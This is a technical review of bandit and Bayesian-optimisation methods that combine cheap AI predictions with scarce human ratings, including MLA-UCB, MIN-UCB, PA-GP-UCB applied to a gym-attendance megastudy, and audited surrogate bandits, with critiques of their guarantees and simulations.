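These figures apply to very long experiments. The bound has a remainder that grows as (ln T)^(5/6), multiplied by an unspecified constant. At 10,000 rounds, (ln T)^(5/6) is about 6.4, compared with 9.2 for ln T. The finite-sample version of the theorem gives an even weaker guarantee. For version B, at a correlation of 0.7 and 10,000 rounds, its leading term improves on the one without predictions only if the pool contains more than 500,000 predictions. The theory explains why the method should work, but the simulations are a better guide to how large a pool it needs.

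### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that true and predicted rewards are jointly normal, which ratings of 0 or 1 are not. Like any corrected mean, MLA-UCB also needs the pool and the test to come from the same population. It chooses a version without looking at the question, which helps because each version then gets a random sample of customers' questions. If the company sent difficult questions to version A, the comparison would be biased even with a perfect judge.

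A batched version of the algorithm relaxes the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. Each pull assigns one arm to a batch of m people, and the algorithm uses the batch averages, which are close to normal even when single rewards are not. The rewards must still have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and the pool must match the test population. The regret again falls by a factor of about 1 − ρ².

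This guarantee requires the batch size m to be at least 8(ln T)⁴, which for 1,000 rounds is more than 18,000 people per batch. Ji and colleagues used batches of 100 in their main simulations, far below this minimum, and the algorithm still reduced regret. Batching also has a practical drawback, since everyone in a batch gets the same arm even if the first few results are terrible.

*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) sketches a more general argument. If the corrected mean stays within its margin at all sample sizes at once with high probability, the short proof for ordinary UCB algorithms also shows that regret grows with ln T. The difficult part is proving that the margin is valid for the data at hand.

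### Simulations with misleading predictions

Ji and colleagues first tested the algorithm on five arms over 1,000 rounds. One arm had a true mean above zero, and the other four had true means of zero. The average predictions were 0 for the best arm and 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the others, so ranking the arms by prediction would have put the best arm last.

MLA-UCB still had lower regret than Cowan and colleagues' algorithm. Its regret fell roughly linearly as ρ² rose, and larger pools of predictions reduced it further until each arm had about 1,000. With at least 500 predictions per arm, MLA-UCB did better at every ρ² above 0.1.

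Some of this advantage probably comes from how the margins are calculated rather than from the predictions. Cowan and colleagues use a simple formula that gives a wider margin than the exact t-distribution requires, especially when an arm has few pulls. In the example of version B, their margin would be about 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the exact distribution without predictions and 0.34 for MLA-UCB with a correlation of 0.7 and a pool of 900. About half of the reduction from 0.45 to 0.34 therefore comes from using the exact distribution. A fairer test would use it for both algorithms. The batched simulations come closer to this because both algorithms use the same type of margin.

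Another experiment used predictions from real machine-learning models. The true reward was a wavy function of two features plus noise, so linear regression predicted it poorly, with a ρ² of only 0.002. A decision tree reached 0.849 when there was no noise, but at the highest noise level its ρ² fell to 0.157, below a neural network's 0.276. Better predictions generally gave lower regret, and with linear regression's useless predictions, MLA-UCB performed about as well as the classical algorithm.

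### Choosing a language model and a video

In the first application, the arms were the proprietary language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. The aim was to find the model that answered exam questions most accurately while sending as few questions as possible to the other two. The questions came from a benchmark that *MMLU-Pro* (2024) presents as a harder version of MMLU, with ten answer options instead of four and more questions that require reasoning.

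The prediction was whether Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that anyone can run without paying per query, answered the same question correctly. Like the predictions made from the customer's question alone, this result cannot rank the arms, but it indicates how hard each question is. Llama can also answer all of the roughly 12,000 questions in advance, which provides a large pool.

The average ρ² was 0.1457, a correlation of about 0.38. Over 1,000 repetitions, regret fell by around 15%, roughly in proportion to ρ². An evaluator could remove the effect of question difficulty entirely by giving every question to all three models, but this would triple the number of paid queries and send most of them to models that turn out to be worse.

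The second application was video recommendation, with data from the Chinese app Kuaishou. Testing a bandit on past data is usually difficult because the records contain only users' responses to the videos they saw. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, avoided this problem by inserting the missing videos into users' feeds over 15 days. The resulting table covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and is 99.6% complete, so a simulation can look up the response for almost any pairing of these users and videos.

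Ji and colleagues used 20 videos as arms and trained a prediction model on the others, using user and video features, as a platform might do for new videos that nobody has watched. The model had to extrapolate to the 20 videos and did not rank them correctly. In each round, the simulation drew a random user, the algorithm chose a video, and the reward was the user's watch time divided by the video's length. Predictions for a separate group of users formed the pool. The average ρ² was only 0.0726, and regret again fell roughly in proportion to ρ², by about 7%.

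The first application measures whether answers are correct, which a computer can check against an answer key, and the second measures viewing behaviour, so neither used human ratings. Viewing behaviour does come from people, but it is an imperfect measure of what they like. A ten-second clip that plays twice scores 2, while a ten-minute film that someone watches for nine minutes scores 0.9. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection favours popular videos, so the results may not carry over to obscure ones.

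Both tests replayed existing data, so the value of MLA-UCB in a live experiment with human raters is still unproven. For the AI judges that Zhou and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, average ρ² ranged from about 8% to 25%. If those values held in a bandit, a company with a large enough pool could expect to reduce regret by roughly the same percentage.

### Predictions with a known average

MLA-UCB uses its pool to estimate the judge's average score. An earlier algorithm, from Verma and Hanawal's *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates* (2021), assumes that the experimenter already knows the corresponding average exactly. In their example, a platform assigns jobs to servers and wants to find the fastest server. Large jobs take longer, and the platform knows the average job size from its records. If one server happens to get large jobs, its times will look worse than they should,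 and the algorithm corrects for this. For normally distributed data, the correction multiplies the main term of the regret bound by 1 − ρ², as in MLA-UCB. Ji and colleagues treat this algorithm as essentially the special case of MLA-UCB with an unlimited pool.

An error in the assumed average biases every estimate, as an unrepresentative pool does. More pulls don't reduce this bias. In simulations, Verma and Hanawal's algorithm did worse than ordinary bandit algorithms when the error was large. An average taken from a pool of 900 would be off by only about 0.017 on typical data, and MLA-UCB widens its margin to allow for this error.

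The extra information may also be missing on some pulls, as when a radio transmitter measures interference before only some of its transmissions. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Control Variates* (Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar, 2026) computes a corrected mean from the pulls that have the information and a plain mean from the others, then averages the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. If half of the pulls have the information and the correlation is 0.7, the best weights reduce the variance by about 32%, compared with 49% when every pull has it.

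This would suit a company whose AI judge sometimes fails to return a score, as long as the failures are random. But the method still requires the true average of the predictions, and in simulations a large error in that average again made the algorithm worse than its competitors. Verma and colleagues also have not proved a regret guarantee for a finite number of rounds, because their weights depend on the data in a way that their proof does not yet cover.

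### Assuming a limit on the bias

Sometimes the predictions cannot be paired with true rewards. A company might have last year's scores from a judge it can no longer run, or sales figures from another country. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) proves that an algorithm cannot safely benefit from such data unless it has some information about how large the bias could be.

The proof compares two situations with identical offline data, which put version B slightly below version A. The data are right in the first situation, but B is slightly better than A in the second. An algorithm that benefits from the data when they are right must give B very few questions. In the second situation, it therefore collects too few ratings of B to detect the error. It still gives B almost as few questions, and its regret is much higher than that of an algorithm with no offline data. Even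 unlimited offline data would not help, because the data would be the same in both situations.

Cheung and Lyu solve this by having the experimenter supply a limit V on the bias of each arm. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper bounds for every arm and uses the lower one. The first is the ordinary bound, calculated from the true rewards alone. The second is calculated from the true rewards and the offline data together, so it has a narrower random margin, but it also includes an added term equal to V times the offline share of the data.

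Suppose version D has an average of 0.40 after 20 ratings at round 200, so its ordinary bound is 0.76. The company also has 900 old scores for D that average 0.42. If it knows that their bias is at most 0.10, the pooled bound is about 0.57, and the algorithm need not choose D while A's bound is 0.76. If it knows only that the bias is below 0.30, the pooled bound is 0.77. MIN-UCB then uses the ordinary bound, so the old scores have no effect.

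In general, offline data for a worse arm reduce regret only if V plus the amount by which the data overrate the arm is smaller than the arm's true gap. With V = 0.10 and data that overrate D by 0.02, the sum is 0.12, which is below D's gap of 0.20, so each old score is worth roughly (1 − 0.12/0.20)² = 0.16 of a human rating. If the data underrated D instead, they would be worth more, because they would push the algorithm away from an arm it should avoid anyway. For version B, whose gap is 0.05, V would have to be below 0.05 unless the data underrated B, and few companies could vouch for an AI judge to that precision.

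Cheung and Lyu's simulations followed this pattern. With four arms, 10,000 rounds and 10,000 offline results per arm, MIN-UCB clearly beat ordinary UCB when the limit was tight and matched it when the limit was loose. An algorithm that always used the pooled bound lost its advantage as the limit loosened.

Best-arm identification has the same problem. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a similar impossibility result and again use a limit on the bias. They calculate both lower and upper bounds and stop when the leading arm's lower bound reaches the highest upper bound among the other arms.

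More recent work still needs a limit. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The adapted method makes one draw from the true rewards alone and another that includes the offline data, then takes the median of three values: these two draws and the average of the true rewards. If the offline data are badly biased, the draw that includes them is usually the highest or lowest of the three, so it isn't the median. In the paper's analysis, offline data about the best arm also reduce regret, whereas MIN-UCB's bound improves only with data about the worse arms.

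When predictions are accurate on average but poor on individual items, MIN-UCB, which uses a known limit on the bias, can need fewer human ratings than MLA-UCB. Suppose an AI judge's scores estimate each version's acceptance rate to within 0.02 but don't predict which replies people will accept. Within each version, the scores then have about zero correlation with human ratings, so they don't help MLA-UCB. With enough scores and the 0.02 limit, MIN-UCB could reject version D after very few human ratings. But it is hard to know whether the limit holds for a new chatbot, because checking a bias of 0.02 from scratch would take thousands of human ratings.

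## Searching for messages that raise gym attendance with a two-task model

MLA-UCB and MIN-UCB learn about each arm separately, so every arm needs its own human ratings. A company can afford those ratings for four chatbots, but not for hundreds of possible customer messages. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions* (Chen and Tong, 2026) introduces PA-GP-UCB, an algorithm for this larger problem. It assumes that similar messages have similar effects, so a human result for one message also improves the estimates for messages like it. Where it has no human results for similar messages, it uses cheap predictions to guide the search. Chen and Tong tested the algorithm with data from a large experiment on gym attendance.

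### The gym megastudy

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment with 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once, on one population and with one measure of success. In this experiment, the measure was weekly gym visits. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise.

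Inverse's *Habit Forming* describes the template that the programmes shared. Members planned their workouts in a calendar, received text reminders, and earned points for each visit, usually worth 22 cents on Amazon. The teams varied the messages and rewards. One programme told members that most Americans exercise and that the share is growing, while another paid a bonus for returning after a missed workout.

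The study's abstract counts 54 programmes, but Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, counts 53 and a control group, whose members averaged 1.48 visits a week. Twenty-four of the 53 programmes produced statistically significant increases of 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week. The most effective one offered a bonus of only about 9 cents for returning after a missed workout, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *a penny for your squats*.

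Milkman and colleagues also asked outsiders to forecast the results, and the forecasts failed to identify the most effective programmes. Collins thinks this was a weak test because each programme received only about 31 forecasts and the programmes' true order is uncertain. By his power calculation, with roughly 1,000 members in each programme, the difference between two programmes has a standard error of about 0.10 visits. Even the best programme was distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. In a later megastudy of 22 messages about vaccination, lay people's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, although they failed to identify the best message. Forecasts of this quality are too unreliable to choose a message on their own, but they could help an experimenter decide which messages to test first.

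### Estimating the effect of an untried message

A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function. Here the function gives the average effect of every possible message, and each message is a point x in a space where similar messages lie close together. Before it is fitted to data, the model treats the effects at any finite set of points as jointly normal, with a covariance that depends on how similar the points are. The formula for the covariance is the kernel. A common choice is the squared exponential, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two points and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) gives a short introduction to Gaussian processes.

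Suppose effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across messages, and ℓ is 0.2. An experiment shows, with almost no error, that one message has an effect of 1.0. A message at a distance of 0.1 has a correlation of 0.88 with the first, so its estimated effect is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 0.4, the correlation is only 0.14, so the estimated effect is 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.99, and we learn almost nothing about that message from the experiment.

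With several noisy results, the estimate and variance at x are

k(K + η²I)⁻¹y and k(x, x) − k(K + η²I)⁻¹kᵀ.

Here y lists the measured effects and η² is the variance of the noise in each. K holds the kernel values between the measured points, k holds those between x and the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. The effects y appear in the estimate but not in the variance, so if the kernel and noise are fixed in advance, the model's uncertainty depends only on where people have been measured, however surprising the results.

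GP-UCB applies the upper-confidence-bound idea to this model, using a multiple of the standard deviation as the margin. It therefore tries both points with high predicted values and points far from any data.

### Adding a predicted score

Chen and Tong model each message as having two unknown scores, a human score and a predicted score. Both follow a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The covariance between one message's human score and another's predicted score is the kernel value for the two messages multiplied by ρ, so ρ is the correlation between the two scores of the same message.

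This correlation is across messages, whereas MLA-UCB uses the correlation across individual replies from a single chatbot. A model that predicts only how hard each customer question is can help MLA-UCB, but it would be useless here because it gives every option the same score. A model that ranks messages well can help PA-GP-UCB even if it cannot predict which members will respond.

The algorithm has two stages. In the offline stage, it queries only the predictor, at a grid of points covering the whole space. It may repeat each query many times. In the online stage, it chooses one point per round and receives both a human score and a new prediction for that point.

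At each point x, let H and P be the estimated human and predicted scores from the online data alone, with standard deviations σ_H and σ_P. Let ρₜ be the correlation that remains between the two unknown scores after those data. Let Q be the estimated predicted score when the offline data are included as well, with standard deviation σ_Q. The corrected mean is

H − λ(P − Q), with λ = ρₜσ_H/σ_P,

and its variance is

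σ_H²(1 − ρₜ²) + λ²σ_Q².

The mean has the same form as the corrected average for a single chatbot, with the model's estimates in place of sample averages. It follows from the ordinary rule for two correlated normal quantities. If the predicted score at x were known to be p, the best estimate of the human score would be H + λ(p − P), with variance σ_H²(1 − ρₜ²). The offline data give only an estimate Q of p, with variance σ_Q². Substituting Q for p gives the corrected mean, and the uncertainty about p adds λ²σ_Q² to the variance.

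The substitution is valid only if the offline predictions provide information about the human score at x solely through the predicted score at x. This is true before the first human rating, but afterwards they can also provide information through the model's errors on other messages. Suppose a neighbouring message got a low human rating and a noisy prediction. Offline predictions for the neighbour help to show whether the model also scores it low or whether people disliked something the model missed. In the second case, people may dislike the same thing about x. Chen and Tong's proof leaves out this information because it treats the two parts of the error as independent. Their formula is exact when the online predictions contain no noise, and otherwise an approximation. Conditioning on all the data at once would use both kinds of information, and the paper's appendix already contains the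 formulas for it.

### One message, step by step

Suppose the human and predicted scores for a single message each have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, with ρ = 0.8. The offline stage puts the predicted score at 1.0 with almost no uncertainty. There are no online data yet, so H and P are 0 and λ is 0.8. The estimated human score is therefore 0.80, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.60.

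The experimenter now tries the message. The human rating is 0.2 and the repeat prediction is again 1.0, both with a noise variance of 0.01. The estimate drops from 0.80 to about 0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The new estimate is close to the rating because the rating is much more precise than the earlier estimate. Without predictions, the same rating would have given an estimate of 0.20 with almost the same standard deviation.

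In the formula, this happens because ρₜ falls from 0.8 to about 0.02. Both scores have been measured closely with the online data, and the small remaining errors come mostly from separate sources of noise, so a better estimate of the predicted score does little to improve the estimate of the human one.

A prediction is therefore worth a fixed number of human ratings at each point. If the prediction is nearly exact, that number is η²ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where η² is the noise variance of one rating relative to the variance between messages. At ρ = 0.8, the prediction is worth 0.02 ratings when η² is 0.01, and 18 ratings when η² is 10. With MLA-UCB, a correlation of 0.8 and an unlimited pool make every rating worth about 2.8 ratings alone, however many the experimenter has collected. PA-GP-UCB should help most when single human results are noisy, and in Chen and Tong's simulations its advantage grew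 as they raised the noise in the human scores.

Predictions are unchecked until humans rate some messages. If every predicted score is 0.5 too high, the estimates for messages far from any rated message are 0.4 too high. The corrected average for a single chatbot would remove such a constant error automatically, but here the experimenter has to remove it beforehand. Otherwise, untested messages will keep looking better than tested ones.

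The error also depends on the assumed value of ρ. If an experimenter assumes 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.5, the typical error at an unrated point is 0.92 instead of the stated 0.60. At a true correlation of 0.4 it is 1.00, no better than ignoring the predictions, and with a useless predictor it is 1.28. In a related setting, Mikkola and colleagues simulated an algorithm that used a fifth as much of its budget on each query to a secondary source as on a true measurement. When that source was irrelevant, the algorithm never reached the low regret of a search without it. PA-GP-UCB doesn't count predictions against its budget, so it can't waste budget on them, but they can still lead it to the wrong messages.

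### The regret guarantee

Chen and Tong prove that, with high probability, the regret of PA-GP-UCB over T rounds is at most

√(C₁β_T T[1 − (1 − R)ρ²]γ_T) + π²/6.

Here β_T sets the width of the confidence bounds, and γ_T measures how much T human ratings could reveal about the function. C₁ is a constant that depends on the noise and ρ. Adding the offline data must cut the variance of the predicted score to at most R times its value under the online data alone, at every point and in every round.

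The improvement Chen and Tong emphasise is the factor √(1 − (1 − R)ρ²). With ρ = 0.8 and R = 0.1, it is √0.424, or about 0.65, which suggests that the bound is about 35% smaller. The factor is 1 if the predictions are uninformative or the offline data add nothing.

Guaranteeing R = 0.1 takes very many predictions because the condition must hold even if the algorithm spends all T rounds at one point and collects T online predictions there. The proof therefore requires about 2T/R repeated predictions at each grid point, or 4,000 for 200 rounds. The grid must also be fine. If prediction noise has a variance of 0.01 and the predicted score changes by at most 1 across the range, a one-dimensional search needs about 316 grid points, or 1.3 million predictions in all. In two dimensions, the same calculation gives about 1.6 billion. Chen and Tong call these conditions extremely conservative, and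 in their simulations far smaller offline samples also reduced regret. Repeating predictions helps only if the model's output varies randomly, because otherwise there is no noise to average out.

The paper goes further and claims that, when R is small enough, ordinary GP-UCB has strictly higher regret than PA-GP-UCB for every experiment length. The proof doesn't support this, because it only compares upper bounds on the two algorithms' regret, and an algorithm can do much better than its bound. For example, ordinary GP-UCB might happen to start with the best message. Its regret after one round would then be zero, and PA-GP-UCB's couldn't be lower.

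The bound for ordinary GP-UCB is known to be loose. With the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, the older bound grows as √(T(ln T)^(d+2)). Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proved a bound for the same algorithm and kernel that grows as √(T(ln T)²). In two dimensions the new bound is smaller by a factor of ln T, which is about 5 at 200 rounds, ignoring constants. Because the bound shrank this much with no change to the algorithm, a 35% difference between bounds is weak evidence about which algorithm has lower regret.

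Even the ratio of the bounds is less favourable than 0.65, because the constant C₁ is larger than C₂, its counterpart for ordinary GP-UCB. With ρ = 0.8, R = 0.1 and both noise variances at 0.01, the ratio is about 0.79. If both noise variances are 1, equal to the variance between messages, PA-GP-UCB has the higher bound even with unlimited offline predictions. The guarantee is therefore weakest when human results are noisy, which is when predictions should help most. The bound is probably too loose in that case, and the simulations are again a better guide.

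### When the prediction is reversed on part of the range

Chen and Tong first tested the algorithm on artificial functions. They drew a random smooth curve over the interval from 0 to 1 to serve as the human score, then mixed it with a second random curve to produce predictions that correlated with the human score at 0.8. To make the predictions misleading, they reversed the sign of the predictions between 0.4 and 0.6, so that the messages with the highest human scores in that range had the lowest predicted scores. This lowered the correlation over the whole interval to about 0.48 on average.

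The offline stage used 1,000 grid points with 1,000 predictions at each, and the online stage had 200 rounds. Two versions of GP-UCB used predictions without correcting them. One added only the offline predictions to its data, and the other added the online ones as well. Both had fairly low regret at first, because the predictions were right over most of the range. But their estimates stayed biased toward the region where the predictions were highest, and they did not find the true optimum. PA-GP-UCB found it and had lower regret by the end.

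Uncorrected predictions can keep a search on a poor message. Suppose an algorithm has 1,000 predictions of 1.0 for one message and counts each as a human rating. Even if it then uses all 200 rounds on that message and people rate it 0.2 on average, its estimate only falls to 0.87. The two-task model avoids this because the human score remains uncertain even after a thousand predictions have established the predicted score precisely.

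The algorithm recovers because human ratings override the predictions near the points it has tried. Chen and Tong attribute the recovery partly to the algorithm's ability to estimate the local correlation, but in the formulas the remaining correlation ρₜ comes from the model's variances and covariances, which depend on where the algorithm has sampled and not on the scores there. If predictions and human ratings disagree completely in one region, ρₜ is the same as if they had agreed.

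The algorithm therefore has to try a point in or near the reversed region, and it may not do so unless its margin of uncertainty is wide. Suppose the best message has a human score of 1.5 and a reversed prediction of −1.2. Its estimated human score is −0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.60. If the algorithm adds two standard deviations, the upper bound is 0.24, and it may never try the message. The multiplier in the theory exceeds 5 by round 200 at 90% confidence, which puts the upper bound above 2. An experimenter who narrows the margin to speed up the search, as people often do in practice, is more likely to miss the best message.

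In other simulations without the reversal, PA-GP-UCB outperformed ordinary GP-UCB at correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It also did better when the offline stage consisted of a single prediction. This is hard to explain, because one prediction is informative only about nearby points, and the online predictions add little when human ratings are this precise. Some of the advantage may have come from another difference between the two programs.

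### Replaying the megastudy

The first replay treated the average attendance in each of the megastudy's 54 conditions as its true score. In each of 200 rounds, the algorithm picked a condition and received its true score plus simulated noise. The predictions came from a small regression model that used the programmes' descriptions. Chen and Tong trained it on half of the conditions, with half of the observations from each. Across all 54 conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.66 with the true scores.

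PA-GP-UCB had much lower regret than ordinary GP-UCB, and 100 offline predictions per condition worked better than 10 or 1. But the correlation of 0.66 was calculated partly on conditions the model had trained on. A model that memorised the results for the 27 training conditions and predicted the overall average for the other 27 would have a correlation of about 0.71, even though it couldn't predict the result of any new programme. So the replay doesn't show how well the model would guide a search for new messages. Chen and Tong also calculated the correlation from the outcomes that the simulated experiment was supposed to discover, whereas a real experimenter would have to guess it or estimate it from a pilot.

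For the second replay, Chen and Tong built a continuous space of messages. They turned each programme's description into a list of word and word-pair weights and compressed these lists into two dimensions, so that programmes with similarly worded descriptions were close together. They fitted a Gaussian process to the 54 averages and treated its estimates on a grid of 10,000 points as the true human scores.

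OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model from 2025, supplied the predictions. Chen and Tong asked it about each programme once with each of three prompts. Two prompts included true results as examples, one for 4 programmes and the other for 12. The third gave only the minimum, maximum and average attendance across the study. All three sets of predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the smoothed scores and led to lower regret than ordinary GP-UCB. The prompt without examples did best. They suggest that it conveyed the right scale without tying the model too closely to a few examples. The 50 simulated runs don't establish which kind of prompt works best, because each prompt produced only one set of predictions and different examples might have reversed the order.

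A correlation of 0.8 is surprisingly high, given how badly the megastudy's human forecasters did at the same task. This may be partly because o4-mini's training data included the results, which appeared in *Nature* in 2021, or news reports describing the winning programmes. The prompts also gave the model some true outcomes or their range, which the human forecasters did not have. Predicting the results of a programme before any were published would be a much harder test.

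### What the search found

The highest point found on the smoothed surface was near several programmes with financial rewards, including two with higher incentives, one that framed small rewards as gains, and one that let members choose between gain and loss framing. Chen and Tong had a language model summarise what these programmes had in common. The resulting hypothesis was that relatively large and frequent rewards work especially well when combined with basic planning and reminders.

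This only partly matches the original results. ThirdAge's *How Effective Is Encouragement to Exercise?* lists the five programmes that stood out. The list includes higher rewards and the choice of framing, but also two bonuses for returning after a missed workout and the message that most Americans exercise and that more are doing so. Chen and Tong don't name the bonuses or that message among the neighbours. The winning bonus was small, which fits poorly with an emphasis on large rewards. Planning and reminders were part of the common template, so they can't explain why some programmes beat others. However, the megastudy could not reliably separate its best programmes, so a search that ends near a different good one may not be wrong.

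The smoothed surface also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. A Gaussian process produced the surface, so nearby points have similar scores, as the algorithm assumes. Real messages with similar wording can have very different effects. Two programmes in the megastudy told members that a high share of Americans exercise, and one added that the share was increasing. Collins notes that the one mentioning the increase raised attendance by 0.345 visits a week while the other lowered it by 0.030, a statistically significant difference. A model that places these messages close together would average the two effects.

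Chen and Tong attribute the almost linear growth in ordinary GP-UCB's regret to a mismatch between its kernel and the surface. They generated the surface with the same family of kernel, so a better length scale might have made GP-UCB a much stronger competitor. In the first replay, an even simpler rule of trying each condition once and then staying with the best would have been hard to beat. It would have finished exploring after 54 of the 200 rounds.

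That rule would work because the simulated human scores were so precise, with a noise variance of 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03). If the scores were in visits per week, each simulated rating had about a fifth of the noise variance of an average over a whole programme with 1,000 members. Matching that precision with real people would take nearly 5,000 gym members per round. If Chen and Tong first stretched the 54 averages to a standard scale, the noise was even smaller in visits per week.

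With realistic noise, good predictions could help more than the replays suggest. Collins's power calculation implies that one member's weekly visits have a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the programmes' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, then by the formula for a single point, a prediction with a correlation of 0.66 would be as informative as results from about 370 members per programme, more than a third of the number who took part. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be as informative as results from fewer than 50. The method's usefulness for a new campaign therefore depends mostly on how well a model can predict the effects of messages whose results it has never been exposed to, and neither replay measured this.

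### Relying less on one assumed correlation

An experimenter can learn from the online results how far to trust the predictor. *LABO* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models the true score as a multiple of a language model's prediction plus a discrepancy that varies from point to point. It re-estimates the multiple in every round from points that have both a prediction and a true score, so the multiple shrinks toward zero if the two turn out to be unrelated. A separate Gaussian process with its own kernel models the discrepancy, which can therefore be smoother or rougher than the predictions. PA-GP-UCB uses the same kernel for both.

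LABO found better solutions than Gaussian-process search without a language model's predictions on six scientific tasks, such as choosing the composition of a battery electrolyte. When the researchers replaced the predictions with random numbers, the search was slower and ended with a worse result, so the predictions contributed to the gain. None of the six tasks measured how people respond to messages. Early in a search, the multiple is also estimated from very few pairs of predictions and true measurements. LABO started with three true measurements in each task, and a poor predictor could look reliable if it happened to match three points by chance.

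Mikkola and colleagues protect the search in another way, using a second Gaussian process, based mainly on true measurements, to suggest the next point to test. The experimenter follows this suggestion unless the joint model is already fairly certain about the score there and the cheaper query is expected to give enough information for its cost. Under the model's assumptions, this limits how much worse the search can be than one without the cheap source. The safeguard still needs a well-chosen kernel, because an overconfident joint model would lead the experimenter to skip necessary measurements.

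### Correcting by model or by random sampling

The corrected mean for a single chatbot is unbiased because people rate a random sample of its replies. PA-GP-UCB instead tests the messages that look promising and uses the kernel and ρ to infer results for the rest. Its error averages zero over all the pairs of functions possible under the model. But for an experimenter's particular predictor and set of messages, the error at an untested point may be large, and more predictions there will not reduce it.

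*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a language model's predictions of participants' outcomes to adjust for chance differences between the treatment groups. In the gym study, a model could predict each member's attendance from their earlier visits. Even a poor model would add no bias, because random assignment makes the groups comparable.

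This adjustment can't estimate the effect of a message that no member has received. The Gaussian process can, but only by assuming that the message resembles others in the ways that affect attendance. An experimenter with many candidate messages could use the two-task model to decide which to try, then randomly assign new members to the few finalists. New members are needed because chance has usually inflated the measured effect of the message that does best in a search. Collins reports that Milkman and colleagues expected the effect of their own best programme to be an overestimate for this reason. In the final comparison, predictions of individual attendance could reduce the number of members needed without letting the model's estimates of the messages' effects influence the result.

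## Deciding whether to measure the true outcome after seeing the prediction

MLA-UCB and PA-GP-UCB measure the true outcome in every round. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) consider an experimenter who can measure only B true outcomes in T rounds, and who sees a free signal before deciding whether to measure each one. Their algorithm is called the Audited Surrogate Bandit (ASB), where an audit means measuring the true outcome for an item that already has a prediction.

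The best arm in this setting can depend on the context, which is whatever the experimenter knows about the person or situation before choosing an arm. A company might find that chatbot version A is better at billing questions and version B at technical ones. In each round of this contextual bandit, a customer asks a question and the algorithm chooses a version to answer it. The algorithm then sees the surrogate, an AI prediction of how a person would rate the reply, and decides whether to pay a person to rate it.

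The surrogate can be an AI judge's score or any other early signal, such as whether the customer asks the same question again. In one of Lee and Kosorok's examples, a health app automatically records people's activity after a reminder, but the effect on their health is harder to assess. ASB fits a model that predicts the true outcome from the context, arm and surrogate. The surrogate is only available after the customer has the reply, so it can only help decide which ratings to collect.

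A contextual bandit can also use predictions before it chooses an arm. In *Learning with Incomplete Context*, Yan, Zhang and Guo (2026) use a model trained on historical data to fill in missing context features. For the company, a missing feature might be a customer's account type.

### Which outcomes are worth measuring

ASB starts with a list of N policies, each of which assigns an arm to every context. It gives each policy a weight and chooses each arm in proportion to the total weight of the policies that choose it, with a little extra exploration. Suppose there are two policies: A-only, which sends every question to version A, and split, which sends billing questions to A and technical ones to B. Their current weights are 0.6 for A-only and 0.4 for split.

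Both policies choose A on a billing question, so rating the reply can't help the company choose between them. They disagree on technical questions, where a rating can help. To score how much a rating would matter, ASB computes a value for each policy. It takes 1 if the policy would choose the arm and 0 if not, subtracts the arm's total weight, and divides by the arm's chance of being chosen. The largest absolute value is the reply's decision relevance. Ignoring the extra exploration, a reply from B to a technical question gives (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5 for the split policy and (0 − 0.4)/0.4 = −1 for A-only, so its decision relevance is 1.5. The same calculation gives 1 for a reply from A, so ASB measures a larger share of B's replies, which are also rarer.

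ASB sets a provisional chance of measuring, say 10%, from decision relevance and the remaining budget, then adjusts it based on the surrogate. Suppose the judge's score is clear-cut for 80% of replies and borderline for 20%, and the model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is 0.2 on clear-cut replies and 0.5 on borderline ones. Making the chance proportional to the typical error gives 7.7% for clear-cut replies and 19.2% for borderline ones, which still averages 10%.

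With selective measurement, a reply with typical error τ and measurement chance π contributes τ²/π to the variance of the policy comparison. For a given average chance, the total is smallest when π is proportional to τ, which gives the proportional rule. In this example, the rule reduces the total from 0.82 with a flat 10% chance to 0.68, a reduction of about 18%. If the typical error were the same at every value of the surrogate, waiting to see the surrogate would not reduce the variance.

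### Why a wrong model does not bias the feedback

Because ASB buys more ratings for doubtful replies, it can't learn from those ratings alone. It combines them with the model's predictions in a corrected feedback value,

h + (Q/π)(Y − h),

where h is the predicted outcome, Y is the true one, and Q is 1 if ASB measures the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. This is the residual correction with inverse-propensity weighting, applied to one reply at a time.

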